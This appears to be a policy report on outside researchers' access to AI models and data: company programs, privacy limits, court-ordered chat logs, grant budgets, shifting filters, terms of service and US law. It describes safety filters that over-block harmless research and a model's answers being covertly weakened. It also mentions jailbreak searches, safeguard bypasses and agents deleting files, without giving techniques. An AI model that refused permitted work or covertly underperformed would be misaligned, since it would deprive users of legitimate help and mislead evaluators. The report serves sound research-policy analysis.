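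The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning those that affect other people or are hard to undo. This conflicts with earlier research suggesting that people keep such work for themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that its partners pursued research it would not have thought to design.

The agreements let the partners publish unflattering findings, but Anthropic could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that Anthropic altered or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the clusters in each study, covering 3 to 4.3 percent of conversations. Anthropic says it cut descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but kept most descriptions of what they were trying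 to do. It gave its partners a reason for each cut. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

Anthropic already knew and trusted the three groups, so the pilot does not show how it would treat strangers or critics. Anthropic's own researchers refine a question over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for the partners, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, which contain less casual and creative material. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a finding from WildChat holds for a commercial product.

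OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange in June. The OpenAI (2026) call for proposals offers each project $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers control study design and analysis, but they share interim findings with OpenAI and go through an agreed review before publishing. OpenAI lists its priority questions, such as effects on jobs, education and small businesses. By August it had chosen a first group of 14 researchers or teams, all to work on economic questions. A study of replies to suicidal users would have fit poorly with these priorities. OpenAI also states that it "will not under any circumstances" share conversation data.

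| Source | Who chose the questions | What outsiders can rerun |
|---|---|---|
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | OpenAI's team and one Harvard economist | Nothing that requires the messages |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | Calculations on the published statistics |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Anthropic | Calculations on the published aggregate data |
| Anthropic's pilot | Three outside groups, with technical advice from Anthropic | Calculations on the clusters and counts, which Anthropic made public |
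| OpenAI's Exchange | Outside researchers, mostly within OpenAI's priorities | Depends on what OpenAI approves for release |

Researchers depend on programs like these unless a law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, gives them a right to data. Neither lets an outsider compare a classifier's label with the user's actual words. This is a serious problem for research on harm that uses Anthropic's tool, because if a question requires Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one, however trivial. Claude also tends to describe minor faults in strong terms, so it may label agreeing with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how often a harm occurs. It recommends multiple-choice questions instead, but it has not published accuracy figures for questions about users' emotions or the model's behavior.

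### Why removing names is not enough

Companies have a good reason to withhold conversations, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Removing names does not make the conversations anonymous. A user might mention a small town, a rare illness and a job at the town's only school, and anyone who knows the town could work out who the user is. The risk grows when a dataset keeps all of one person's conversations together, because readers can combine details from each one.

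In 2006, AOL published the web searches of about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for services in her town and for people with her surname. Chatbot users often write whole paragraphs about their lives, so a chat history can contain far more clues to the user's identity than a list of searches.

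Companies can face lawsuits over what they share. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users accuse OpenAI of misleading them about privacy, alleging that workers at other companies review conversations without users' consent. OpenAI would presumably face similar complaints if it gave conversations to universities.

Reporting only on groups reduces the risk that someone could be identified. For its pilot, Anthropic required each cluster to contain a minimum number of users and conversations. It then gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. The team identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. This is reasonable evidence that the released data are safe, at least against a small team with limited time.

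Minimum cluster sizes also remove rare harms from the results. Suppose a company requires at least 100 conversations in a cluster, one conversation in 2,000 involves suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot responds badly in 5 percent of those. Bad replies to suicidal users would then occur in one conversation in 40,000, so a sample would need about 4 million conversations, on average, to include 100 of them.

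| How often the harm occurs | Expected cases in 250,000 conversations | Conversations needed to expect 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 1 million |
| 1 in 40,000 | About 6 | 4 million |

In a study the size of Anthropic's, the six cases would disappear or merge into a broader cluster. A researcher who wanted to compare teenagers with adults would need an even larger sample. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare cases.

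Sometimes a company has to suppress larger numbers as well, because readers could use them to work out a small one. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so a reader can tell that the remaining one showed high frustration. OpenAI's Signals uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures to prevent this kind of deduction. Noise that changes a count by ten hardly matters if the count is 10,000, but it makes a count of six useless.

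A company could find more cases by searching for distress before it draws the sample. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05 percent, it would find about 10,000 relevant messages among 20 million. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives a daily total more than 100 times that 20 million. If 5 percent of the replies to the relevant messages were bad, researchers would have 500 to study, enough to meet most minimum case counts. Clinicians would still have to read a sample to weed out false alarms. They could do this in a secure research environment, where approved researchers read records on controlled machines without taking copies.

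### Twenty million conversations in court

Lawyers have obtained ChatGPT conversations that researchers have not. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

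OpenAI objected, citing its users' privacy. Wang replied that OpenAI had not explained why users would be inadequately protected by its removal of identifying details and by a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with the evidence. She also cited a case in which a California judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of 5 million records.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The sample is a tiny share of the logs OpenAI keeps, which number in the tens of billions according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*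 (2026) reports that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI has complied. In July, the publishers asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). On November 2, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

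The 20 million conversations would probably be enough to study replies to suicidal users. If one in 2,000 involves suicidal thoughts, about 10,000 would be relevant. But the publishers obtained them to look for copied articles, and the protective order prevents them from passing the logs to researchers. A court can also punish a party that breaks such an order, whereas a company that shares data with a university can usually rely only on a contract. The orders therefore do not show that OpenAI could safely give the same logs to any academic who asked, though they weaken the claim that it can never share conversations safely.

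The case also shows how de-identification can make data less useful. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* the publishers' allegation that OpenAI removed so much from the sample that the court called it unusable. The publishers also allege that OpenAI already had about 78 million anonymized conversations for its own analysis. Heavy redaction could cause the same problem for a researcher studying distress, because a user's age, illness or family situation may help identify the person but also be needed to judge whether the chatbot's reply was safe.

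## What can a researcher do with an ordinary account or a grant?

Researchers without a court order or an agreement with an AI company can still test its models as ordinary customers, paying to send queries through the API. Suppose a university team wants to know how often an AI agent fixing a program deletes files it was told to keep. Black-box access is enough for this, and according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, anyone can open an account and start immediately. But the team needs money to run the tests and may need the university's permission. It also needs the model to stay the same until the tests are finished.

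### Credits, free accounts and public computing

Several AI companies give researchers credits to use their APIs. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for research on the responsible use, risks and social effects of AI. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 for work on AI safety topics it considers a high priority. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites applications from a wider range of fields but doesn't specify an amount. The US government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot program gives researchers public and donated computing. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists AI safety among the program's focus areas.

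| Program | Who can apply | What they get | For how long | How often applications are decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities, other research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits | 12 months | Every three months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Not stated | Monthly |
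| Google's Gemini Academic Program | Faculty, research staff and PhD students | Credits and permission to send more queries per minute | Google can withdraw both at its discretion | Monthly |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Researchers at selected research universities | Free accounts for the researcher and up to four colleagues | Not stated | Not stated |
| NAIRR pilot | US-based researchers at universities, nonprofits, public agencies and some small companies | Computing time and other resources | 12 months, or up to three for a start-up project | Monthly, or in about two weeks for a start-up project |

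Researchers with an OpenAI or Anthropic award get the same models as any customer and must follow the same usage rules. Anthropic's program excludes unreleased models and fine-tuning. Either company can suspend a team for trying to make a model misbehave, even if it gave the team credits to study safety. Anthropic may exempt researchers, but only those who already work closely with one of its employees. It directs others who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to a program that pays for reports of them.

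Applicants may wait months for credits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, credits arrive four to six weeks after each quarterly review. A team that applied in July 2026 to study GPT-5.6 Sol would have waited for the September review and received its credits in October at the earliest, when GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. The team could not have transferred the credits if its lead researcher then moved to another university. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to those it rejects.

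In its 2025 survey of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The last three did publish the weights of their best models, but researchers need suitable hardware to run them.

NAIRR can provide that hardware. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* recommends it for jobs that need hundreds of specialized chips, and notes that it also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. In September the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a center to coordinate the program, run its website and support its users. The center should make NAIRR easier to use, but the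 award does not fund more chips.

The largest program is for scientists who use AI in their own work. OpenAI promises free accounts to 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026 and 100,000 through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, 2026). They get ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, which are less convenient than an API for running thousands of identical tests.

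Researchers can do a lot of safety work with ordinary access. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which participants mostly use public APIs and open models, and over 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers. But they also had funding and mentoring from Anthropic's researchers, so a team with only $1,000 would probably produce less.

### Permission from the university

A researcher who is awarded access may still not have permission to use it. Lavinda (2026) calls this the "authorization gap" in *After the Award*. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public documents of 15 programs on September 19, 2026, and kept the ten that met set criteria, such as being open to academics and still accepting applications. AI companies ran six of these, universities or consortia ran three, and the tenth was NAIRR.

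Lavinda then used AI models to classify the documents twice, without giving either pass the other's results. The original hypothesis was that the programs would contain many hidden requirements, steps that a researcher can't complete alone and the program doesn't list as a condition. Both passes found only three across all ten programs. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but they were much less clear about what happens after an award.

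| What the documents leave out | Programs, first pass | Programs, second pass |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 | 7 |
| Who is liable for how the award is used | 5 | 7 |
| A clear path from award to intended use without further action by the institution | 8 | 9 |

The last row is the most striking and the least certain, because it combines confirmed, possible and unclear obstacles. Only the first pass found a confirmed obstacle, in one program, and the second pass rated that program "possible". The two passes chose the same category for five of the ten programs, although most of their disagreements were between "possible" and "unclear". The row therefore mainly counts programs whose documents don't settle the question, which is weaker evidence than a count of researchers who were blocked. The figures on duration are firmer because the passes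 agreed on every program, but AI models can make the same mistake twice, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people who read the documents separately.

Lavinda also described their own experience as the lead researcher on an award of 25 accounts at a US university. The university's policy told staff to contact its technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked the department what approval was needed, proposing that supervised students use the accounts with only public scientific information. The system created a ticket, but nobody had sent a substantive reply after 18 days, or by the time Lavinda published the paper.

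One case can't show how common such delays are, and the date of the request comes from Lavinda's own account. Staff may have been reviewing the request without telling her, and eighteen days isn't an unusual wait for a university office. But Lavinda had no deadline to hold the university to and no named person to ask, and some awards expire after a year even if unused. A request from a team that planned to provoke a model into harmful behavior would probably raise more questions than Lavinda's did.

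Lavinda recommends that programs report how many awards researchers use and how long they take to start. Universities could publish who decides on requests, what evidence they need, and how soon researchers can expect an answer. The University of Maryland already lists its routes for obtaining Claude, including those it doesn't support centrally.

### What $1,000 can show

Once the team has permission, its budget limits what it can conclude. Suppose it wants to show that the agent wrongly deletes files in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Even at that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could wrongly delete files in up to 100 of them.

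If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1/10,000, this gives 29,956 trials, all without a failure. A test designed to allow one failure needs about 47,400.

The cost depends on the length of each trial. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Rereading text that Anthropic has stored from an earlier step costs $0.20 per million tokens.

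One run costs $7.80 if the task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 100 steps, and incurs no extra charge for storing text. This assumes that at each step the model rereads everything that came before, writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and receives 1,000 tokens of tool results.

| | Tokens in one run | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | 208,000 | $8 | $1.66 |
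| Earlier text that it rereads | 10.7 million | $0.20 | $2.14 |
| Text that it writes | 100,000 | $40 | $4.00 |

At that price, 30,000 runs cost about $234,000, or 234 typical awards. Real tasks can cost more. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent $26.54 per task to run its index on Fable 5.2, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A short question, with 500 tokens in and 500 out, costs 2.4 cents.

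| Kind of trial | Trials that $1,000 buys | Failure rate that the team can rule out if none fails | Cost of 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | About 41,700 | Above 1 in 14,000 | $720 |
| Agent task described above | 128 | Above 1 in 43 | $234,000 |
| Task in Artificial Analysis's index | 37 | Above 1 in 13 | $796,000 |

One award is therefore enough to test a chatbot's short answers to this standard, but far too little to test an agent on long tasks. Companies increasingly sell their models as agents, so the tests that a small grant can't cover are becoming more important.

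Someone also has to check the results. Paying the same model to read each 210,000-token transcript once adds about $50,000. If the checker catches only half the failures, the team needs twice as many runs. In this example, the team could instead compare the files before and after each run, which is cheap and reliable, but the results of a test for deception can't be checked that way.

Time is another constraint. TrustList lists the model's output speed as 98 tokens a second, at which the model needs about 17 minutes to write the text for one run. At that speed, 30,000 runs one after another would take almost a year, so the team has to do many at once, which can exceed the company's limits on how fast a customer may send queries. Google's academic program raises these limits, while OpenAI asks researchers to apply separately for an increase.

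The calculation is also valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of what customers ask for. If the team repeats one task 30,000 times, it learns only about that task. The team could use a cheaper model, but the result might not apply to Fable 5.2.

With $1,000, the team would do better to look for failures than to try to rule them out. It could use its 128 runs on situations that make deletion likely, such as a full disk or an ambiguous instruction. A single failure would prove that the problem exists, so the company could start to fix it, but would not show how often the problem affects customers.

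### When the product changes during the study

Other researchers can check a result only if they can test the same model. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not give clear enough information about versions, including changes to the filters around a model. Companies now give advance notice of some retirements. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, according to TrustList. That is a year after its release, which may not be long enough for one team to finish and publish a study and another to repeat it.

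A company can change how a model behaves while still selling it under the same name. Claude Fable 5, the first version of Anthropic's Fable line, changed several times in its first two months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released it with filters that sent many requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. |
| June 10 | Anthropic promised to make one set of hidden limits visible. |
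| June 12 | Anthropic suspended it for all users. |
| July 1 | It returned with a new filter that blocked more harmless coding requests. |
| August 6 | Anthropic updated the biology filter to reduce false alarms. |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the suspension followed a US government order to keep the model from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A team that began testing at launch would have had three days before losing access. If it resumed in July, it could not simply combine the new results with the earlier ones, because the filters had changed.

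Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic said it would deliberately weaken the model's answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. The statement appeared in the model's system card, a 319-page document on its safety and abilities. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologized and decided to make the limits visible.

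These limits affected 0.03 percent of requests, and most customers would never have met them, but a tester of AI research skills would have sent the kind of request they affected. That tester would have recorded a weakened answer as the best the model could do and so underestimated its abilities. With an open refusal, the tester at least knows that the result is missing.

Anthropic's visible filters also caused trouble for testers at launch. In its apps, flagged requests went to the weaker Opus 4.8, while API customers got a refusal unless they had set up the same fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected several independent tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 came second with 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, but 94th with 56 percent when the evaluation company Vals AI counted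 refusals as failures.

The 93 percent score measures what a customer gets from the two models together, and the 56 percent score measures Fable 5 alone with its filters on. A test of dangerous capabilities has to measure the model without its filters, which neither score does.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 percent of user sessions triggered a filter. Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. Ordinary users ask fewer questions about science and security than testers do, so Anthropic's average is a poor guide to how many results a researcher will lose.

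Agents also read more text that might trigger a filter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results. If each step of an agent's task had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a filter, the chance of at least one interruption over 100 steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5 could start a task and Opus 4.8 could finish it, and testers had to search a separate log to find the switch. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, so a team may spend part of its grant on requests that return no answer.

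The tester may not see why the model acted. Fable models reason in text before they answer, but Anthropic gives customers only a summary of that reasoning, and its filters look for attempts to extract the full text. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned about the agents' motives by reading their full reasoning. A customer who watched an agent delete a file would see only its actions and a summary, and could easily mistake a deliberate deletion for a careless one.

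Testers who want to keep their questions secret must also decide whether to let a developer store them. Anthropic keeps all queries to Fable models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, although it promises not to train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 under those terms. Anthropic has since planned a system that would let large customers keep the data on their own machines, but an academic with an ordinary account is unlikely to qualify.

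### Models for approved organizations

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, which is meant for work that those filters would block. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programs, and Mythos costs the same as Fable.

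Money is therefore not the obstacle for most academics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites applicants with "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research". A virologist developing a vaccine fits that description better than a political scientist testing whether the model would help build a weapon. Anthropic also reports its main hacking scores only for Mythos 5.2, so a researcher with access only to Fable 5.2 can't check them.

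The security argument for these limits is that a defender and an attacker can make the same request. A company that repairs a power plant's software and a criminal who wants to shut the plant down may both ask the model to find flaws in that software. Anthropic can't tell them apart by the wording, so it checks who is asking. If it exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim to be researchers too.

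Biology research also carries a risk of misuse. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model outperformed specialized protein models without any training for the task. People could use this ability to design better treatments or a dangerous virus.

The filters can't be perfect, so Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a minor way around the filters is then more likely to get harmless answers than dangerous ones. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", which would disable all the safeguards, and found none before launch. The UK AI Security Institute did make some progress toward one in a short test.

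The episode that led to the June suspension shows how this caution can hinder researchers. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then found that much weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases, accepting that the filter would raise more false alarms in ordinary coding. Researchers lost access to harmless answers, while the filter kept little from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. But the next bypass might be much more dangerous, and Anthropic would not know that in advance.

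### Is the gap between insiders and outsiders growing?

*Model access for third-parties*, an online post from late June 2026, argues that company employees will increasingly have better models than outside safety researchers. It gives five possible causes, in order of expected severity:

1. Companies never release their best models to the public.
2. They release them months after employees start using them.
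3. They add safeguards that don't apply to employees.
4. They charge too much or limit how many queries outsiders can send.
5. They don't let outsiders fine-tune the models or use other methods to improve performance on a task.

The argument about delay depends on how quickly AI improves. Let U(T) be the factor by which the best model at time T, measured in months, speeds up research. An outsider who is three months behind gets a speedup of U(T − 3), so the insider's advantage is U(T) / U(T − 3). This ratio stays constant if U doubles at regular intervals, but it grows if each doubling takes less time than the last, even when the delay stays at three months.

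The post illustrates this with a forecast for software research. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders who get access three months later would work about twice as fast. By February 2029 the figures would be 84 and 9, and by May 2029, 1,700 and 84. The insiders' advantage would grow from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold in under a year. The forecast assumes a dramatic acceleration in progress, and the post warns that it probably overstates the gap, because much outside research would benefit less from AI than software does. The logic is sound, but it gives reason to expect a growing gap only if progress accelerates this way.

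Events since June have gone partly against the post's ranking. The post gave perhaps a 10 percent chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that anyone could buy. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to the public and cut the price by a fifth. Releases have continued, but outsiders can't see what the company uses internally, so they can't tell whether the gap between public and internal models has stayed small.

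The post's author had not heard of safety researchers losing work to refusals triggered by safeguards, but several people replied that they had. One reported that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, was blocked fairly often while reviewing strategy documents. Another person said that the evaluation organization Apollo had no access to Fable without its strict filters on AI research. These are informal reports from a few people soon after the launch, and Anthropic has since adjusted some of the filters. The reports do show that the filters affected work unrelated to weapons or hacking.

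One reply also distinguished between using AI to do research and studying the AI itself. A researcher who wants help with code or mathematics mainly needs the strongest model available. Someone who studies how models behave needs fine-tuning, access to internal activations, and the ability to write the start of a model's response. An ordinary account, even on the day of a model's release, would not provide most of these. The same reply was fairly hopeful that this could change, because as AI companies grow, they will have reasons to build secure versions of these tools for employees they don't fully trust, and could then offer them to outside researchers at little extra cost.

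## Which research do terms of service and the law put at risk?

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company agrees to its terms of service, which include a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. The company can close the account of anyone who breaks this policy. A researcher can test whether an agent deletes the wrong files without asking for anything the policy forbids, but testing whether the same model will write a phishing email requires a forbidden request.

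### Why a safety test can break a contract

Many safety tests consist of asking a model for forbidden things and counting how often it refuses. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, explain that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit undesirable replies, so a tester can break the rules even if the model never gives a bad answer. If a tester sends 500 requests for tips on hiding an eating disorder and the model refuses them all, the tester has still arguably broken the company's policy 500 times.

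Stanford HAI noted in February 2025 that company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security. Yet in July 2023 many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Some companies reward people who report security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, but few protect people who report that a model gives dangerous answers.

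Terms of service and the law mainly threaten tests of misuse and of the safeguards against it. Tests of accuracy, political bias, or how a chatbot replies to someone who describes feeling hopeless carry little risk because they mostly use questions that any customer might ask.

Researchers can avoid account bans by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues found that red teaming was concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason, and on OpenAI's models, which were widely used and easy to reach through an API. But even downloaded models come with a license, and Llama 2's license allowed Meta to end a user's rights. If researchers choose models to avoid bans, the public will learn least about the products of the strictest companies, whether or not those products are the most dangerous.

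### Five companies' terms

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared terms collected in November 2025 from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They started with Anthropic's clauses because these were the most comprehensive, then checked whether each of the other companies had an equivalent. Several of the clauses could affect research.

| What the terms restrict | Companies with a specific clause | Research it could affect |
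|---|---|---|
| Abuse of the platform, which often includes getting around safeguards or bans | All five | Jailbreak tests |
| Breaking into computers or networks | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Tests of hacking skills |
| Developing weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI | Tests of whether a model would help someone build one |
| Harmful content, such as material that promotes suicide or eating disorders | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google | Tests of whether a model would produce it |
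| Misinformation | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Tests of whether a model would write propaganda |
| Impersonation, including passing a chatbot off as human | Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek | Experiments in which participants don't know they are talking to a machine |
| Inferring people's emotions | Anthropic; OpenAI for workplaces and schools | Studies that use a model to sort text by mood |
| National security or intelligence work without the company's approval | OpenAI | Projects with military or intelligence funding |

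If a company is missing from a row, that does not mean it permits the activity. xAI has no specific clause on weapons, for example, but all five companies prohibit illegal activity. Short, vague terms can also make research harder than long ones do. Anthropic's terms are the most extensive of the five and explicitly prohibit more activities, but a team can see in advance which parts of a study might cause problems. Davidson and colleagues had difficulty establishing which of Google's overlapping documents applied to Gemini.

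The last three rows mostly affect people who use a model as a research tool rather than to test its safeguards. OpenAI also prohibits classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, which is a large part of computational social science. It doesn't allow using a person's traits or a profile alone to predict whether they will commit a crime. Davidson and colleagues think this could rule out using its models to study which online behavior precedes violence.

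Some clauses have exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow the inference of emotions for medical or safety reasons, so a study of whether a chatbot recognizes a suicidal user would probably qualify. OpenAI allows national security work after its own review, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting one. A researcher who disagrees with a company's reading of its terms may also have to argue the case far from home. xAI's terms require disputes to be heard in Texas, and DeepSeek's require them to be heard in Hangzhou.

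Davidson and colleagues analyzed documents and did not interview researchers, so their comparison shows what a company could object to but gives no evidence that any company has closed an academic's account for studying emotions. The documents are also a year old. Davidson and colleagues found no changes by January 2026, but some conditions that matter to testers are newer, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage of queries to its Fable models. A team on a three-year grant would need to reread the terms regularly, since a change could stop the project.

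Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research with ethical oversight, including research on sensitive topics. They would model it on existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets.

### How often do companies suspend researchers?

Only AI companies could count how many researchers' accounts they have suspended, and even they may not know which customers are researchers. By March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

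The case the paper describes involves the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, who was investigating whether Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

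The examples in Longpre and colleagues' paper are good evidence that companies have suspended researchers, but not of how often, because they were gathered informally from people who wanted the rules to change. Longpre and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction, since they mostly heard from people who had gone ahead with their research, not those too worried to start. They describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

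Fear of being banned may harm research more than bans themselves do, and a count of suspended accounts would not capture that harm. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they had reasons to choose milder topics, to test text when images would reveal more, and to share their most sensitive findings only with close contacts.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts in total from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. **These totals do not show how many of the accounts belonged to researchers.** They include accounts of people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and one person can open many accounts. The almost eightfold increase could come from more users, more fake accounts, better detection or stricter rules. If one in 10,000 of the banned accounts belonged to a researcher, that would be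 1,140 accounts in six months, but at one in a million it would be about 11.

The figures on appeals are more informative. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. So a banned researcher with a good explanation has some chance of getting an account back. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found no evidence that Anthropic had an appeals process. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by also publishing how many appeals came from people who said they were doing research, how many of those succeeded, and how long they took.

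### What US law adds

Breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime, and a company that sued for breach of contract would have to show its losses from the breach. Most researchers therefore have more reason to fear losing an account than a lawsuit. But two federal laws, on computer misuse and on copyright, allow companies to sue on other grounds and can also lead to prosecution.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". For years, companies and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms had exceeded their access. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to make in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a license plate for money. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had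 not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose.

A researcher with a valid account who asks a forbidden question is in a position similar to Van Buren's, because both are allowed to use the system and only their purpose breaks the rules. But the court didn't decide whether a contract can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can. If the researcher uses a jailbreak, the company could argue that they got past a barrier. That argument seems weak when the barrier only affects what the model writes, and stronger when the researcher reaches something no customer may see, such as another user's conversations. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the law on such attacks is complicated.

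In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A suspended researcher who opens a second account under another name is therefore taking a much bigger legal risk than one who sends a forbidden prompt. A company that sues under the Act would usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

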